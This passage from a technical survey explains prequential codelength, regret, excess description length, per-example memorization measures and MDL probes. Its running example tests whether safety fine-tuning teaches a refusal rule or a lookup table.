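Blier and Ollivier give a second figure of 24.1 kbit for the variational code on MNIST, which doesn't change the ranking. Under the prequential code, an MNIST label took 0.07 bits on average and a CIFAR-10 label took 0.9 bits, compared with 3.3 bits under the uniform code.

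The prequential runs retrained the networks each time the amount of data doubled, from 8 to 32,768 examples for MNIST and from 10 to 40,960 for CIFAR-10. The best network had eight convolutional layers on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network used data augmentation (altered copies of the images) and batch normalization (a rescaling of the network's internal signals). The same architecture produced a longer code without those two techniques, so the code length depends on the training procedure as well as the network.

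The size of the gap surprised Blier and Ollivier because, under the assumptions of classical theory, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach the same length as the data grow. Deep networks violate those assumptions. Changing the prior did little to improve the variational code, and Blier and Ollivier did not settle what caused the gap.

Their test with fake labels, described above, used the variational code, not the prequential one. But their proof about random labels covers every code, so encoding such labels for MNIST with the prequential code would almost certainly take at least 199 kbit, less a few bits. It could take considerably more if the network memorized the early labels and became confident about the later ones.

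### Choosing a baseline

A codelength of 142 bits looks short next to 1,000, but 1,000 is the right comparison only if the labels are balanced. If 95% of the requests are ones to refuse, a code that ignores the requests and gives "refuse" a probability of 0.95 every time needs

1,000 × (0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32) ≈ 286 bits.

A model that had learned only to refuse nearly everything would therefore appear to compress the labels by 71%.

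The receiver doesn't need to know the 95% in advance. A counting code predicts each label from the frequencies so far, starting each count at a small positive number so no label has probability zero. If both counts start at 1, the 1,000 labels take about 292 bits. *KG-MDL* (2023), which uses such codes to find patterns in databases of linked facts, notes that the total code length depends only on the final counts, not on the order of the items. The analyst can therefore compute this baseline once and use it for every ordering of the data.

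The problem is worse when the labels are written replies. After a few dozen examples, a model may predict a stock apology almost perfectly, and these easily predicted tokens lower the average bits per token without showing that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One remedy is to count only the bits for the decision to refuse or answer. Another, which requires a second training run, is to train a copy of the model on the same replies shuffled among the requests. The codelength of that copy is a suitable baseline because the copy can learn the label frequencies and the stock phrases but nothing about which requests to refuse.

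A pretrained model may already predict the labels well before any safety training, so the prequential total also needs to be compared with the original model's code length. If the original model encodes all 1,000 labels in 142 bits, a prequential total of 142 bits shows that the model has a rule but not that safety training produced it.

### Example order

An informative example saves more bits if it comes early. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) reports an extreme case with a network that predicts which points in space lie inside an object. The network received nine patches of surface points, only one of which covered the tested feature. When that patch came first, the codelength at the feature fell from 4.99 to 0.046 bits per point. When it came last, the other eight patches first raised the codelength to 9.06 bits, and the ninth then lowered it to 0.015. The network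 had the same nine patches by the end in both cases. It received them as context and did not train on them, but codelengths are added up along the way in the same manner in fine-tuning.

According to Donoway and colleagues, random shuffling adds variance to the codelength but doesn't change its expected value. They recommend using the same order for every model in a comparison or averaging over orders. How many orders are enough is less clear. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures how surprising each response in a series is, given the earlier ones, and averages over 50 or 100 random orders. A run with fewer orders ranked neighboring cases wrongly, but the paper did not test values in between. Using 50 orders takes 50 times the computation, which is practical for 1,000 safety labels and a small adapter but hardly for a large training run.

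*Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* reports that Rissanen made a different proposal, to use whichever order gives the shortest code. This is risky when testing whether a model learned a rule or a lookup table, because the order can reveal the labels. If the sender may put all 500 refusals first, the receiver only needs to know where they stop. A fair total would include the bits needed to specify the order, which is about 8,500 bits for one of all possible orders of 1,000 examples. It is simpler to shuffle the examples without looking at the labels.

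When a model's predictions depend on the order of the earlier examples, averaging the predictions gives a shorter codelength than averaging the codelengths. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after one ordering and 0.5 after another, the two codelengths average 0.58 bits. The average prediction is 0.7, which has a codelength of 0.51 bits. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) proves that sensitivity to order increases expected codelength in this way, and that averaging the predictions removes the increase. But the averaged predictor does better than a single run does on average, so its codelength does not describe the one model a developer would deploy.

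### Block schedule and training settings

Large blocks lengthen the code because an outdated model encodes the labels near the end of each block. In the invented example, the rule learner's last 600 labels take 12 bits if it trains again after 400 labels. If the analyst skips that round of training, the model trained on the first 200 labels encodes the last 600 at 0.1 bits each, or 60 bits in all. The total rises from 142 to 190 bits, although the final model is identical.

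Smaller blocks take more computation. Retraining on CIFAR-10 after every label would mean training 50,000 networks on an average of 25,000 examples each. If the number of passes over the data stays the same, that is 25,000 times the work of training one network on everything, compared with about 1.6 times for Blier and Ollivier's doubling schedule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, also let their blocks grow exponentially, because the loss tends to change with the logarithm of the amount of data. They trained a new network at every block boundary, and averaged ten runs for training sets of up to 500 examples and three for larger ones. The "extreme computational cost," as they put it, still limited them to small networks and toy images.

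The learning rate can have a similar effect. With a low rate, a model may stay near chance for hundreds of examples and reach the same final accuracy after several more passes. The prequential code encodes those hundreds of labels at full length, and the later passes do not shorten their encoding. Schedules that lower the learning rate toward the end of training are also difficult to apply, because new data keep arriving in prequential training. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, say it is not obvious how to adapt these schedules.

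An analyst can tune the settings to get the shortest code, but the choice of settings also carries information. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) counts the architecture, initialization, optimizer and its settings as part of the model description, and warns that the description grows if those choices encode facts about the particular data. Reporting which of 250 settings worked best takes about 8 bits. That is negligible compared with the tens of thousands of bits for CIFAR-10, but it would add 6% to the rule learner's 142 bits.

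### Warm starts

When a new block arrives, the analyst can retrain the network from its initial weights or continue from the current ones. Continuing takes less compute, but networks trained first on part of the data and then on all of it often generalize worse than networks trained on all of it from the start.

Bornschein and colleagues found signs of this on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. With a lot of compute, retraining from scratch gave shorter codes than any method that continued from earlier weights. One network trained continuously for the shortest code ended with a test error of 32.0%, compared with 28.1% after conventional training. Continuing from earlier weights can therefore change the learned function as well as the codelength, so the analyst should compare the final model with a conventionally trained one. In safety training, retraining "from scratch" would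 mean going back to the pretrained model, which takes far less compute than repeating the pretraining.

### Duplicates

Suppose the 1,000 requests are 250 different ones, each appearing four times in random order. A lookup learner with perfect recall needs one bit to code the label for the first copy of each request and none for the other three. The 250-bit total looks like learning, but the learner remains at chance on every new request.

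Bornschein and colleagues consider the prequential code better than an ordinary test set at handling duplicates. If a photo collection contains three or more copies of everything and a random 10% is set aside for testing, a pure memorizer scores almost perfectly, because nearly every test photo also occurs in the training set. Under the prequential code, the memorizer's total at least includes the bits needed to encode the label of each first copy. This protects only an analyst who knows how many first copies there are, because the total has to be compared with the right baseline, which here is 250 bits rather than 1,000.

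Safety data often contain near-duplicates, such as one harmful request in several wordings or a template with the name of the chemical changed. Removing exact copies won't catch these. It works better to group the variants and put each group in a single block. The model then encodes the labels for all the variants before training on any of them, so a lookup learner again needs about one bit for each label. However, someone has to decide what counts as a variant. If the groups are too broad, the model may have to predict the labels for a whole category of harm before training on any examples of it. That test is harder than the original, though more useful for some purposes.

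### Large models and the first few labels

A large network trained on a handful of examples can fit them perfectly and then make confident mistakes on the next ones. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best network used fewer bits than the uniform code on each new label after 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't drop below the uniform code's until 5,000. With only 1,000 labels in all, as in the safety example, such a network could end with a longer total than the uniform code even though it had begun to learn a rule.

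They addressed this by switching between models, encoding each block with whichever one did best on it and sending that choice too. Switching among a uniform code, a small network and two versions of the large one reduced the CIFAR-10 total from 45.3 to 34.6 kbit, and switching among copies of one network trained for different numbers of passes gave 34.9 kbit. The final test accuracy was 93.3% in every case, so nearly a quarter of the original codelength reflected bad early predictions rather than a worse final model. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) objects that the result describes one switching pattern rather than a class of models.

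To reduce the overconfidence, Bornschein and colleagues calibrate the network by rescaling its outputs with a single adjustable number. This makes all its predictions more or less confident without changing which class ranks first. They evaluate the network on each new batch, use the batch to adjust that number, and only then train the network on it. Calibration requires almost no extra computation. On CIFAR-10, calibration alone reduced one network's codelength from about 46.7 to 45.9 kbit. Combined with two changes to the training method, it reduced the codelength to 33.6 kbit.

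Slow early learning can also reflect a real difference between learners. In another experiment, Bornschein and colleagues superimposed three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and always used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 examples, networks given only the red channel performed about as well on held-out images as those given all three. The red-only network's codelength was about 430 bits shorter, and nearly all of the difference arose in the first 2,000 examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the green and blue digits. A long prequential code can therefore mean that irrelevant features made the rule hard to find, even if the model had learned it by the end of training.

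### Cheaper estimates

Bornschein and colleagues also developed a way to estimate the codelength in one continuous run. After scoring each new batch, the network trains on it and on old examples from several "replay streams". Each stream reads through the earlier data in order and occasionally jumps back to the beginning, so the computer can read from disk instead of holding everything in memory. In hundreds of runs with different settings, this method gave the shortest codes for most computing budgets. The exception was CIFAR-100 with a large budget.

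The best CIFAR-10 codelength was about 31.9 kbit, shorter than Blier and Ollivier's switching code. On MNIST, the total codelength fell from 4.10 to about 3.0 kbit while the test error stayed at 0.5%. Someone who saw only those two totals might conclude that the second network had found a simpler rule. The best replay run needed about 0.25 to 2.3 times as many operations as the best conventional run, depending on the network.

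The estimate that takes the least extra compute uses the losses from an existing training run. Training software computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights, so the losses from the first pass over the data add up to a prequential codelength. Losses from later passes don't count because the model has already trained on those labels. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses loss curves this way to estimate how much structure a model has absorbed from a dataset, and recommends the method for crude estimates and for ranking datasets. The estimate may be much too high for a small safety dataset, because a thousand examples in batches of 32 give only 32 updates in the first pass, and the model may not learn the rule until the third pass.

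If the labels are whole replies, even a perfect estimate includes many bits that have nothing to do with learning. Qiu and colleagues split the expected codelength into two sums over the training steps:

E[L] = Σ H + Σ KL(P* ‖ Pₜ).

Here H is the entropy of the data at each step, P* is the true distribution and Pₜ is the model's distribution at step t. Even a perfect predictor would need as many bits as the first sum to encode the data. If 1,000 replies have 100 tokens each, and each token has one bit of unpredictable wording, that sum is 100,000 bits, a hundred times the size of the table of safety answers. Differences in wording between two sets of replies could easily obscure the difference in code length between a rule and a table.

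The length of the teacher-and-student code described in the previous section excludes this entropy, because the code sends only the picks that steer the student. Qiu and colleagues estimate that computing this length takes about 2.33 times the operations and twice the memory of ordinary training, or about 1.33 times the operations if checkpoints of the teacher already exist. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives a higher estimate, 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential method, because drawing text from the teacher can be slow. The method works only for models that can generate their own training examples, as language models can. It measures the student rather than the model that the developer trained.

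## Separating the bits that generalize from the bits that were memorized

A prequential codelength is a single total that combines three kinds of bits. Some gave the model information about what requests have in common, some gave it only the answers to particular training requests, and some encoded labels that it still can't predict well when training ends. Two subtractions help to separate them.

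### Regret and excess description length

Let L be the prequential codelength of n training labels. Once training is over, after however many passes through the data, the final model has a training loss, which is its average codelength per training label, and a test loss, which is its average codelength per label on fresh cases from the same distribution. Regret and excess description length (EDL) are then

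regret = L − n × training loss,

EDL = L − n × test loss.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives an identity that links them:

regret = EDL + n × (test loss − training loss).

Blier and Ollivier interpret regret as the information in the trained weights about the training labels. A receiver without the weights needs L bits to decode the labels, while a receiver with them needs only n × training loss, so the difference is the information the weights supply. Marty and colleagues picture the same quantity as the area between the loss curve and its final level. EDL, which Donoway and colleagues introduced, counts only the information that also helps with new cases. The last term in the identity is the generalization gap, measured in bits instead of errors and multiplied by the number of labels.

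For example, suppose the invented rule learner from the previous section finishes with a training loss of 0.01 bits and a test loss of 0.02 bits, while the invented lookup learner finishes with a training loss of 0 bits and a test loss of 1 bit.

| | Rule learner | Lookup learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential codelength | 142 | 1,000 |
| Regret | 132 | 1,000 |
| EDL | 122 | 0 |
| n × (test loss − training loss) | 10 | 1,000 |

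Of the rule learner's 132 bits of regret, 122 generalize. None of the lookup learner's 1,000 bits do.

Regret alone would not have been enough to tell the learners apart. A model that stays at chance for 900 labels and then suddenly learns a complicated rule has a regret of 900 bits, nearly as high as the lookup learner's, but its EDL is also 900 bits. A low EDL is ambiguous too, because both the lookup learner and a model that had already learned the rule before safety training have an EDL near zero. Only the test loss distinguishes them.

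Anyone with a test set can measure the gap without the prequential code. EDL adds a size in bits for the part that generalizes, but this size reflects how much label information the model needed to learn the rule, not how useful the rule is. The rule learner's test loss fell from 1 bit to 0.02, which saves 980 bits on 1,000 new labels, yet its EDL is only 122 bits. Donoway and colleagues split the improvement per label into two parts: the initial loss minus the average loss during the first pass, here 1 − 0.142 = 0.858 bits, and EDL divided by n, or 0.122 bits. A model that learns the same rule faster has a lower average loss and therefore a lower EDL.

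Computing EDL requires only the first-pass losses and the final test loss. Surplus description length, an older, related measure, subtracts the lowest achievable loss, which is rarely known in practice, instead of the test loss.

### When EDL can be negative

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average if the cases are independent draws from one distribution and no training step raises the expected test loss. The model encodes each label before training on it, so the label's expected codelength equals the model's test loss at that point. The expected prequential codelength is therefore the sum of the test losses along the first pass. EDL subtracts the final test loss from each of them. Since the expected test loss never rises during training, none of these differences is negative on average, and neither is their sum.

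The guarantee depends mainly on the condition on training steps. Donoway and colleagues call a training method that satisfies this condition "population-monotonic". Their examples include gradient descent with a suitable step size on convex losses, and any method that stops before it overfits. A method may violate the condition if, for example, it trains far past the best stopping point or memorizes the training data at the expense of generalization. The guarantee may therefore fail for the models that a test for lookup tables is meant to detect.

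This affects the first of their toy models, in which the labels are random. They state that expected EDL is then zero, because the training labels don't help predict the test labels. That is correct for the lookup learner above, which gives each answer a probability of 50% when a request is new. But suppose it goes through the data many more times and becomes so confident that it gives one answer 90% on every new request. Its test loss is then 1.737 bits per request, as in the earlier example of overconfidence. The first pass still took 1,000 bits, so EDL is 1,000 − 1,737 = −737. Regret is still 1,000 bits, and the gap term has grown to 1,737.

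The published proof doesn't rule out a negative EDL on its own bounds. It shows that the expected prequential codelength is at least n log k for k possible labels, and that the expected test loss is at least log k. EDL is the first quantity minus n times the second, so lower limits on both don't determine its sign. To exclude negative values, the proof relies on the general theorem, which assumes that training never makes the expected test loss worse. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL can be negative for other training methods. They treat a large negative value per example in very large datasets as a sign that the model absorbed information specific to its training set. An analyst looking for lookup tables should therefore expect an EDL of zero or below.

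Random labels can also produce a positive EDL. If the model initially gives "refuse" a probability of 90% and needs 100 coin-toss labels to correct this, those labels take about 174 bits to encode instead of 100. If it predicts 50% from then on, its EDL is 74 bits. The model has learned that half the labels are refusals, which holds for new requests, but it has learned nothing about which requests to refuse. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to near zero in their own experiments with permuted labels, but it is safer to run this control for each model than to assume the same result.

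Chance is also a problem with small datasets. Donoway and colleagues show that the standard deviation of EDL grows roughly as √n when the test set is at least about as large as the training set. If the codelengths of individual labels vary by about one bit, the total for 1,000 labels varies by about 32 bits. A small test set increases the variation, because the calculation multiplies any error in the test loss by n. With 100 test requests and the same variation per label, this error is about 100 bits, nearly as much as the rule learner's whole EDL.

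### What EDL counts as general

The other toy models show which kinds of learning increase EDL. In one, a single example eliminates many hypotheses. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, then sees a request that only one of them would refuse, and the correct label is "refuse". The learner had given that label a probability of 1/1,024, so it takes 10 bits to encode. The learner now knows the rule, and this single yes/no label has added 10 bits to EDL.

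Donoway and colleagues give the contribution as log k bits, where k is the number of possible labels. But they assume that only one rule predicts the observed label and that the same number of rules predicts each label. Both assumptions can be true only if there are as many labels as rules. The example also doesn't show that yes/no labels usually carry many bits, because a label with a probability of 1/1,024 almost never occurs. Averaged over all 1,024 rules, the example's label carries about 0.01 bits, and no yes/no label can carry more than one bit on average.

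A model with very few candidate rules is the more realistic case for safety training. If pretraining has left only two candidates, refusing harmful requests or answering everything, a single training example with a harmful request provides the one bit needed to choose between them. EDL is then 1, almost the same as for a lookup table, although the model now handles every new request correctly. *Bits That Count* reports that in language models, too, a few bits from a single example can sometimes be enough to reach much of a model's maximum performance.

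Like the average loss, EDL gives little weight to rules that apply to rare requests. If 1% of 1,000 requests are in a rare language and their labels start at one bit each, a complete rule for that language adds at most about 10 bits to EDL, well within the sampling noise. Developers usually compensate by deliberately collecting harmful requests, so these make up a larger share of the training data than of real traffic. But if the test set reflects real traffic, EDL compares two different distributions and can come out too high or too low. It is better to apply the identity to each category of request separately, using test cases from that category.

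In the toy model of coverage, a task has K separate concepts, and the learner can predict the labels for a concept only after seeing one example of it. If knowing a concept saves Δ bits per label, then after n random examples the expected EDL is about

KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and Δ = 1, EDL is about half a bit after 10 examples, 26 bits after 100, and almost 100 bits after 1,000. EDL per example peaks after about 179 examples. Early examples add little because most test cases still involve concepts the learner hasn't seen.

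Donoway and colleagues use this model to explain why the benefit of each example can rise before it falls. The model also shows a weakness of EDL as a test for memorization. The learner has only a lookup table with 100 entries, one for each concept, and would perform at chance on a 101st concept. Its EDL is still 100 bits because every test case belongs to a concept from the training set. If the concepts are categories of harm, a learner can have a high EDL and still be unable to recognize any new category.

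Duplicates have a similar effect. In the earlier example with 250 different requests in four copies each, the lookup learner's prequential codelength is 250 bits. If the test set contains the same 250 requests, the test loss is zero and EDL is 250. If every test request is new, the test loss is one bit and EDL is 250 − 1,000 = −750, because n counts each copy. EDL equals 250 − 250 = 0, the right answer for a lookup table, only if the analyst removes the copies from both the training and test sets.

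The last toy model separates format from capability. Suppose every refusal uses the same stock phrases, which at first take 20 bits per reply, and the model learns them steadily over the first 50 replies. Over those replies, the phrases take about 50 × 20 / 2 = 500 bits in total. The model then predicts the phrases just as well in new replies, so the test loss doesn't cancel these bits, and EDL includes all 500. A model that memorized which requests to refuse but learned how refusals are worded would therefore have a higher EDL than the rule learner. Scoring only the decision to refuse or answer, as described earlier, avoids this. Donoway and colleagues also suggest teaching the format beforehand.

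### Can regret predict test performance?

Computing EDL requires a test set, so Yang and colleagues proposed using regret, which requires only the training data. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, varying the architecture and training settings, and compared regret with the generalization gap. Each CIFAR-10 network learned from a subset of 15,000 images, in up to 40 blocks of increasing size.

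Among CIFAR-10 networks with a training accuracy above 85%, regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.921 with the gap in loss and 0.917 with the gap in classification error. For the same networks, the best rival measure, which combines information in the weights and internal activations, reached 0.84 and 0.72, and a measure based on the weights alone reached 0.25 and 0.08. On CIFAR-100, the correlations with regret were also above 0.9. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks, which got fewer than a quarter of their training labels right, had negative regret. A description length can't be negative, and Yang and colleagues attribute the result to severe underfitting.

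The correlations are less impressive than they look, because part of them is built in. Dividing the identity by n gives

regret / n = EDL / n + (test loss − training loss).

The left side is the predictor Yang and colleagues used, and the term in parentheses is the gap in loss they wanted to predict. If EDL per label were the same for every network, the two would correlate perfectly whatever the networks had learned.

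Each block serves as a small test set before the network trains on it. On CIFAR-10, the last block contains about 12% of the images, or roughly 1,800, and a network trained on the other 88% encodes them. Its loss on them is bound to resemble its loss on the official test images. The experiment therefore shows mainly that held-out performance on one part of a dataset predicts held-out performance on another. The loss on the last block alone would be a useful comparison, but none of the rival measures is a held-out loss. One practical advantage of regret over setting aside a test set is that the final model can train on every label.

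Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for trusting regret. They prove that expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, using a code based on how often the training method would produce those weights from the same inputs with different labels. Blier and Ollivier had made this connection informally. The proof requires the trained model to give its training labels at least as high a probability as someone could assign them from the inputs, the training method and the final weights. Yang and colleagues say this condition fails when a network underfits and also "under strong memorization", when the weights nearly determine the labels.

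The lookup learner's regret can understate the information in its weights. Suppose its final model gives each of the 1,000 training labels a probability of 0.99. The labels together then have a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, which is a codelength of 14.5 bits. The regret is therefore 1,000 − 14.5 = 985.5 bits. The weights hold the full 1,000 bits, because someone who could read the table in them would know every label with certainty. The shortfall is never more than the final model's total codelength for the training labels, so it is small for any model that fits them well.

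The generalization bound that Yang and colleagues derive from this result has a more serious problem. It starts with m + n labeled cases and splits them at random into m for training and n for testing. For a network with a errors on the training cases, the bound on test errors is the largest number b for which

Bucket(m, n, a, b) ≥ (δ / 2) × 2^(−2E[R]/δ) / C(m+n, m),

where R is the regret, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and C(m+n, m) is the number of possible splits. Bucket is the probability that, if there are a + b errors in all, a random split puts at least b of them in the test set.

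Suppose the network makes no training errors but gets every test case wrong, so that b = n. Exactly one split puts all n errors in the test set, so Bucket equals 1/C(m+n, m). Training errors can only make it larger. The threshold on the right is always smaller than 1/C(m+n, m), because the two factors in front are below 1. So b = n always satisfies the condition, and the bound allows every test label to be wrong, however low the regret. The C(m+n, m) term appears because the proof also includes the length of a description of which cases were in the training set. For 1,000 training and 1,000 test cases, that description takes about 1,994 bits. A second bound, for training methods that involve randomness, includes the same term and therefore also allows every test label to be wrong.

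This theory therefore gives no useful guarantee for regret. The bounds based on compressed weights, described earlier, avoid this term because the analyst fixes the code before drawing the training data.

### How many bits a model holds about one example

EDL and regret are totals for a whole dataset. To find out which answers a model memorized, an analyst needs a figure for each one. Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. The number of memorized bits in an example x is

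max(0, log₂ [p_trained(x) / p_reference(x)]).

If the reference model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.99, the trained model has memorized 0.985 bits. If the reference model already gives it 0.97, the trained model has memorized only 0.03 bits. Morris and colleagues designed the measure this way because reproducing a training example does not prove memorization. A model that can do arithmetic will give the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ whether or not that question was in its training data.

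The number of bits counted as memorized depends on the reference model. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) warns that a higher probability than the reference gives can come from reusable structure, from exposure to the particular text, or from both. In fine-tuning, using the original model as the reference would make the rule learner look like a memorizer. If the original model gives every safety label 50%, the rule learner would be counted as having memorized 990 bits and the lookup learner 1,000. A better reference is a copy of the model fine-tuned on different requests from the same distribution. The copy has learned any rule that the training teaches but has not seen the answers in question. Against this reference, the lookup learner still scores 1,000 bits, while the rule learner scores only about 10, much like the gap term in the identity.

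For random data, the reference is known exactly, which let Morris and colleagues measure the capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter mentioned earlier. Each of their sequences had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, and so carried 704 bits. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so almost none of the extra precision was used for memorization. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) measured capacity for factual knowledge, such as the capital of a country, and found 2 bits per parameter.

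On real text, the test loss rose as the size of the dataset in bits approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model which can no longer store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads to generalization. They present this as one theory. The larger datasets also gave the model more text to learn from, which could have lowered the test loss directly.

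Another experiment tested whether the models could continue training texts word for word. With very small training sets, the models completed every text from a 32-token prompt. As the training set grew, the success rate fell but did not reach zero. It approached the rate for texts the models had never seen, so with large training sets, successful completions came from generalization. Similarly, a safety-trained model that repeats a refusal from its training set word for word may be following a general pattern rather than reciting a memorized example.

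### Memorization in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often adjusts only a LoRA adapter, which can store less than a full model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the random-sequence method to adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* On a model with 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, while LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored about 1.5 times as much as equally large adapters on the attention layers, which combine information across tokens.

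By these figures, the rank-1 change to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix discussed earlier could hold roughly 16,000 bits, though it takes up 131,072 bits in storage. That is still about 16 times the size of the 1,000-bit table of safety answers. Adapters usually change many matrices at once. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-1 adapter across all linear layers stored more than a million bits, and the total was still rising when training stopped.

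Sources disagree about whether higher ranks store more per parameter. Tan and colleagues found that storage rose from 2.39 bits per parameter at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that higher ranks store more in total, but that lower ranks can store more knowledge per parameter. The results may differ because Tan and colleagues tested random tokens, while the 2026 paper tested knowledge.

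Capacity is how much an adapter could memorize. To measure how much it does memorize during an ordinary task, Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on three-digit addition, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already do most of the sums. They counted the bits the adapter saved relative to the original model on 2,000 training answers, then subtracted the bits it saved on 2,000 unseen answers. The result is the gap term from the identity, corrected for any difference in difficulty that the original model already showed. They also trained control adapters on other additions to correct for the remaining differences between the two sets of sums.

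Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both raised accuracy on unseen sums from 77% to about 95%. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones that earn a higher reward. With the controls subtracted, supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. The larger figure is only 0.1 bits per answer. An adapter with room for millions of bits therefore memorized very little, which fits the argument that limited capacity is not what makes fine-tuning find a rule. But the original model could already add, so the result may not carry over to a task it would have to learn from scratch.

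In a second task, the model had to copy a field from a personnel record in the prompt. Tan and colleagues hid secrets among the training examples, such as a user's code that appeared only in the answer. Each eight-digit secret contained 26.4 bits. After three passes through the data, the supervised fine-tuned model had stored 4.5 of those bits if the secret appeared once in the training set, 18.9 if it appeared four times, and 23.8 if it appeared 16 times. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on unseen records, so the supervised model had learned the copying rule as well as memorizing the secrets, but the test questions measured only whether it had learned the rule.

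GRPO stored none of the secrets, because the model almost never guessed them and so gave it almost no correct answers to reinforce. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, at most 10 of 1,536 sampled answers were right. GRPO could probably still memorize which training requests to refuse, because a model choosing between refusing and answering will often sample both, and the reward can then reinforce the right choice for each request separately. GRPO did memorize in the addition task, where the model often sampled the right answer.

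Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, studied word-for-word memorization on a larger scale. They fine-tuned models on a million text sequences for one pass, then tested whether each model, given the first 50 tokens of a sequence, produced the next 50 exactly. They excluded sequences that the original model could already complete. The share of sequences Pythia-1.4B memorized ranged from 0.015% for general web text to 4.6% for a collection of emails from the company Enron. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83, so going from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters would multiply it by between 4 and 16.

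Borkar and colleagues could largely predict which sequences a model would memorize before fine-tuning it. They trained a classifier on features of the original model, such as how poorly it predicted a sequence and how much one training step on the sequence improved that prediction. In most settings, the classifier ranked a memorized sequence above one that was not memorized at least 90% of the time. They then removed the 10% of sequences that the classifier ranked as most likely to be memorized and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B again. Memorization of computer code fell from 3.72% to 1.87%, and on three other datasets it nearly disappeared. Removing a random 10% made little difference.

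Among sequences that were equally easy for the original model to learn, the memorized ones usually shared many more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In safety data, the stock refusal is the most repeated text, so by this measure a model could "memorize" it thoroughly. That would not show whether the model had learned a rule for when to use it.

All of these measures need either the model's probabilities or its training data. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs only the model's outputs. They altered the prompt in small steps that a human would ignore and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. A memorized answer should disappear abruptly when the wording changes, while an answer based on a rule should degrade gradually. Across eight code-writing models and 19 benchmarks, the largest drops ranged from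 below 0.1 to about 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. Djiré and colleagues note that a sharp drop can also mean that the model never learned enough about that kind of problem. The method could reveal refusals that come from a lookup table dependent on exact wording, but small changes to trained requests cannot show how the model would respond to a new kind of harmful request.

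## Description-length probes of a model's internal representations

Researchers use probes to study questions such as whether harmful and harmless requests look different inside a model before it answers. The measures so far don't show this, since they use the model's weights, losses or replies. As a language model processes a request, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations or representation. The analyst runs the model on labeled requests without changing its weights, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from them. If the probe is accurate on requests it wasn't trained on, researchers usually conclude that the activations encode the labeled property.

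That conclusion can be wrong, because the probe also learns. It may find a clean separation between harmful and harmless requests in the activations, or it may use the activations only to identify individual words and memorize which label goes with each word.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorize. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using English sentences in which each word has one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. They then built a control task by giving each distinct word one random tag for all sentences, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb wherever it appeared. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorize them word by word.

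| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons also learned most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting by switching off random neurons during training, made that probe's selectivity slightly worse.

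Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on the first of ELMo's two contextual layers than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe used the words' identities to guess their tags.

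Control tasks are still a standard check. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses them for probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One control shuffles the labels among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so recognizing the position alone gives a probe no advantage.

However, selectivity depends heavily on the probe. On one layer of ELMo, it ranged from 3.4 to 33.0 for the same part-of-speech task. The analyst has to search for a probe that does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, and a probe tuned this way for one property may not suit another.

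### Counting the probe's effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) evaluated probes by the codelength of the labels instead of accuracy. The sender and receiver both have the frozen language model and can compute its activations, so the code covers only the probe and any remaining uncertainty about the labels.

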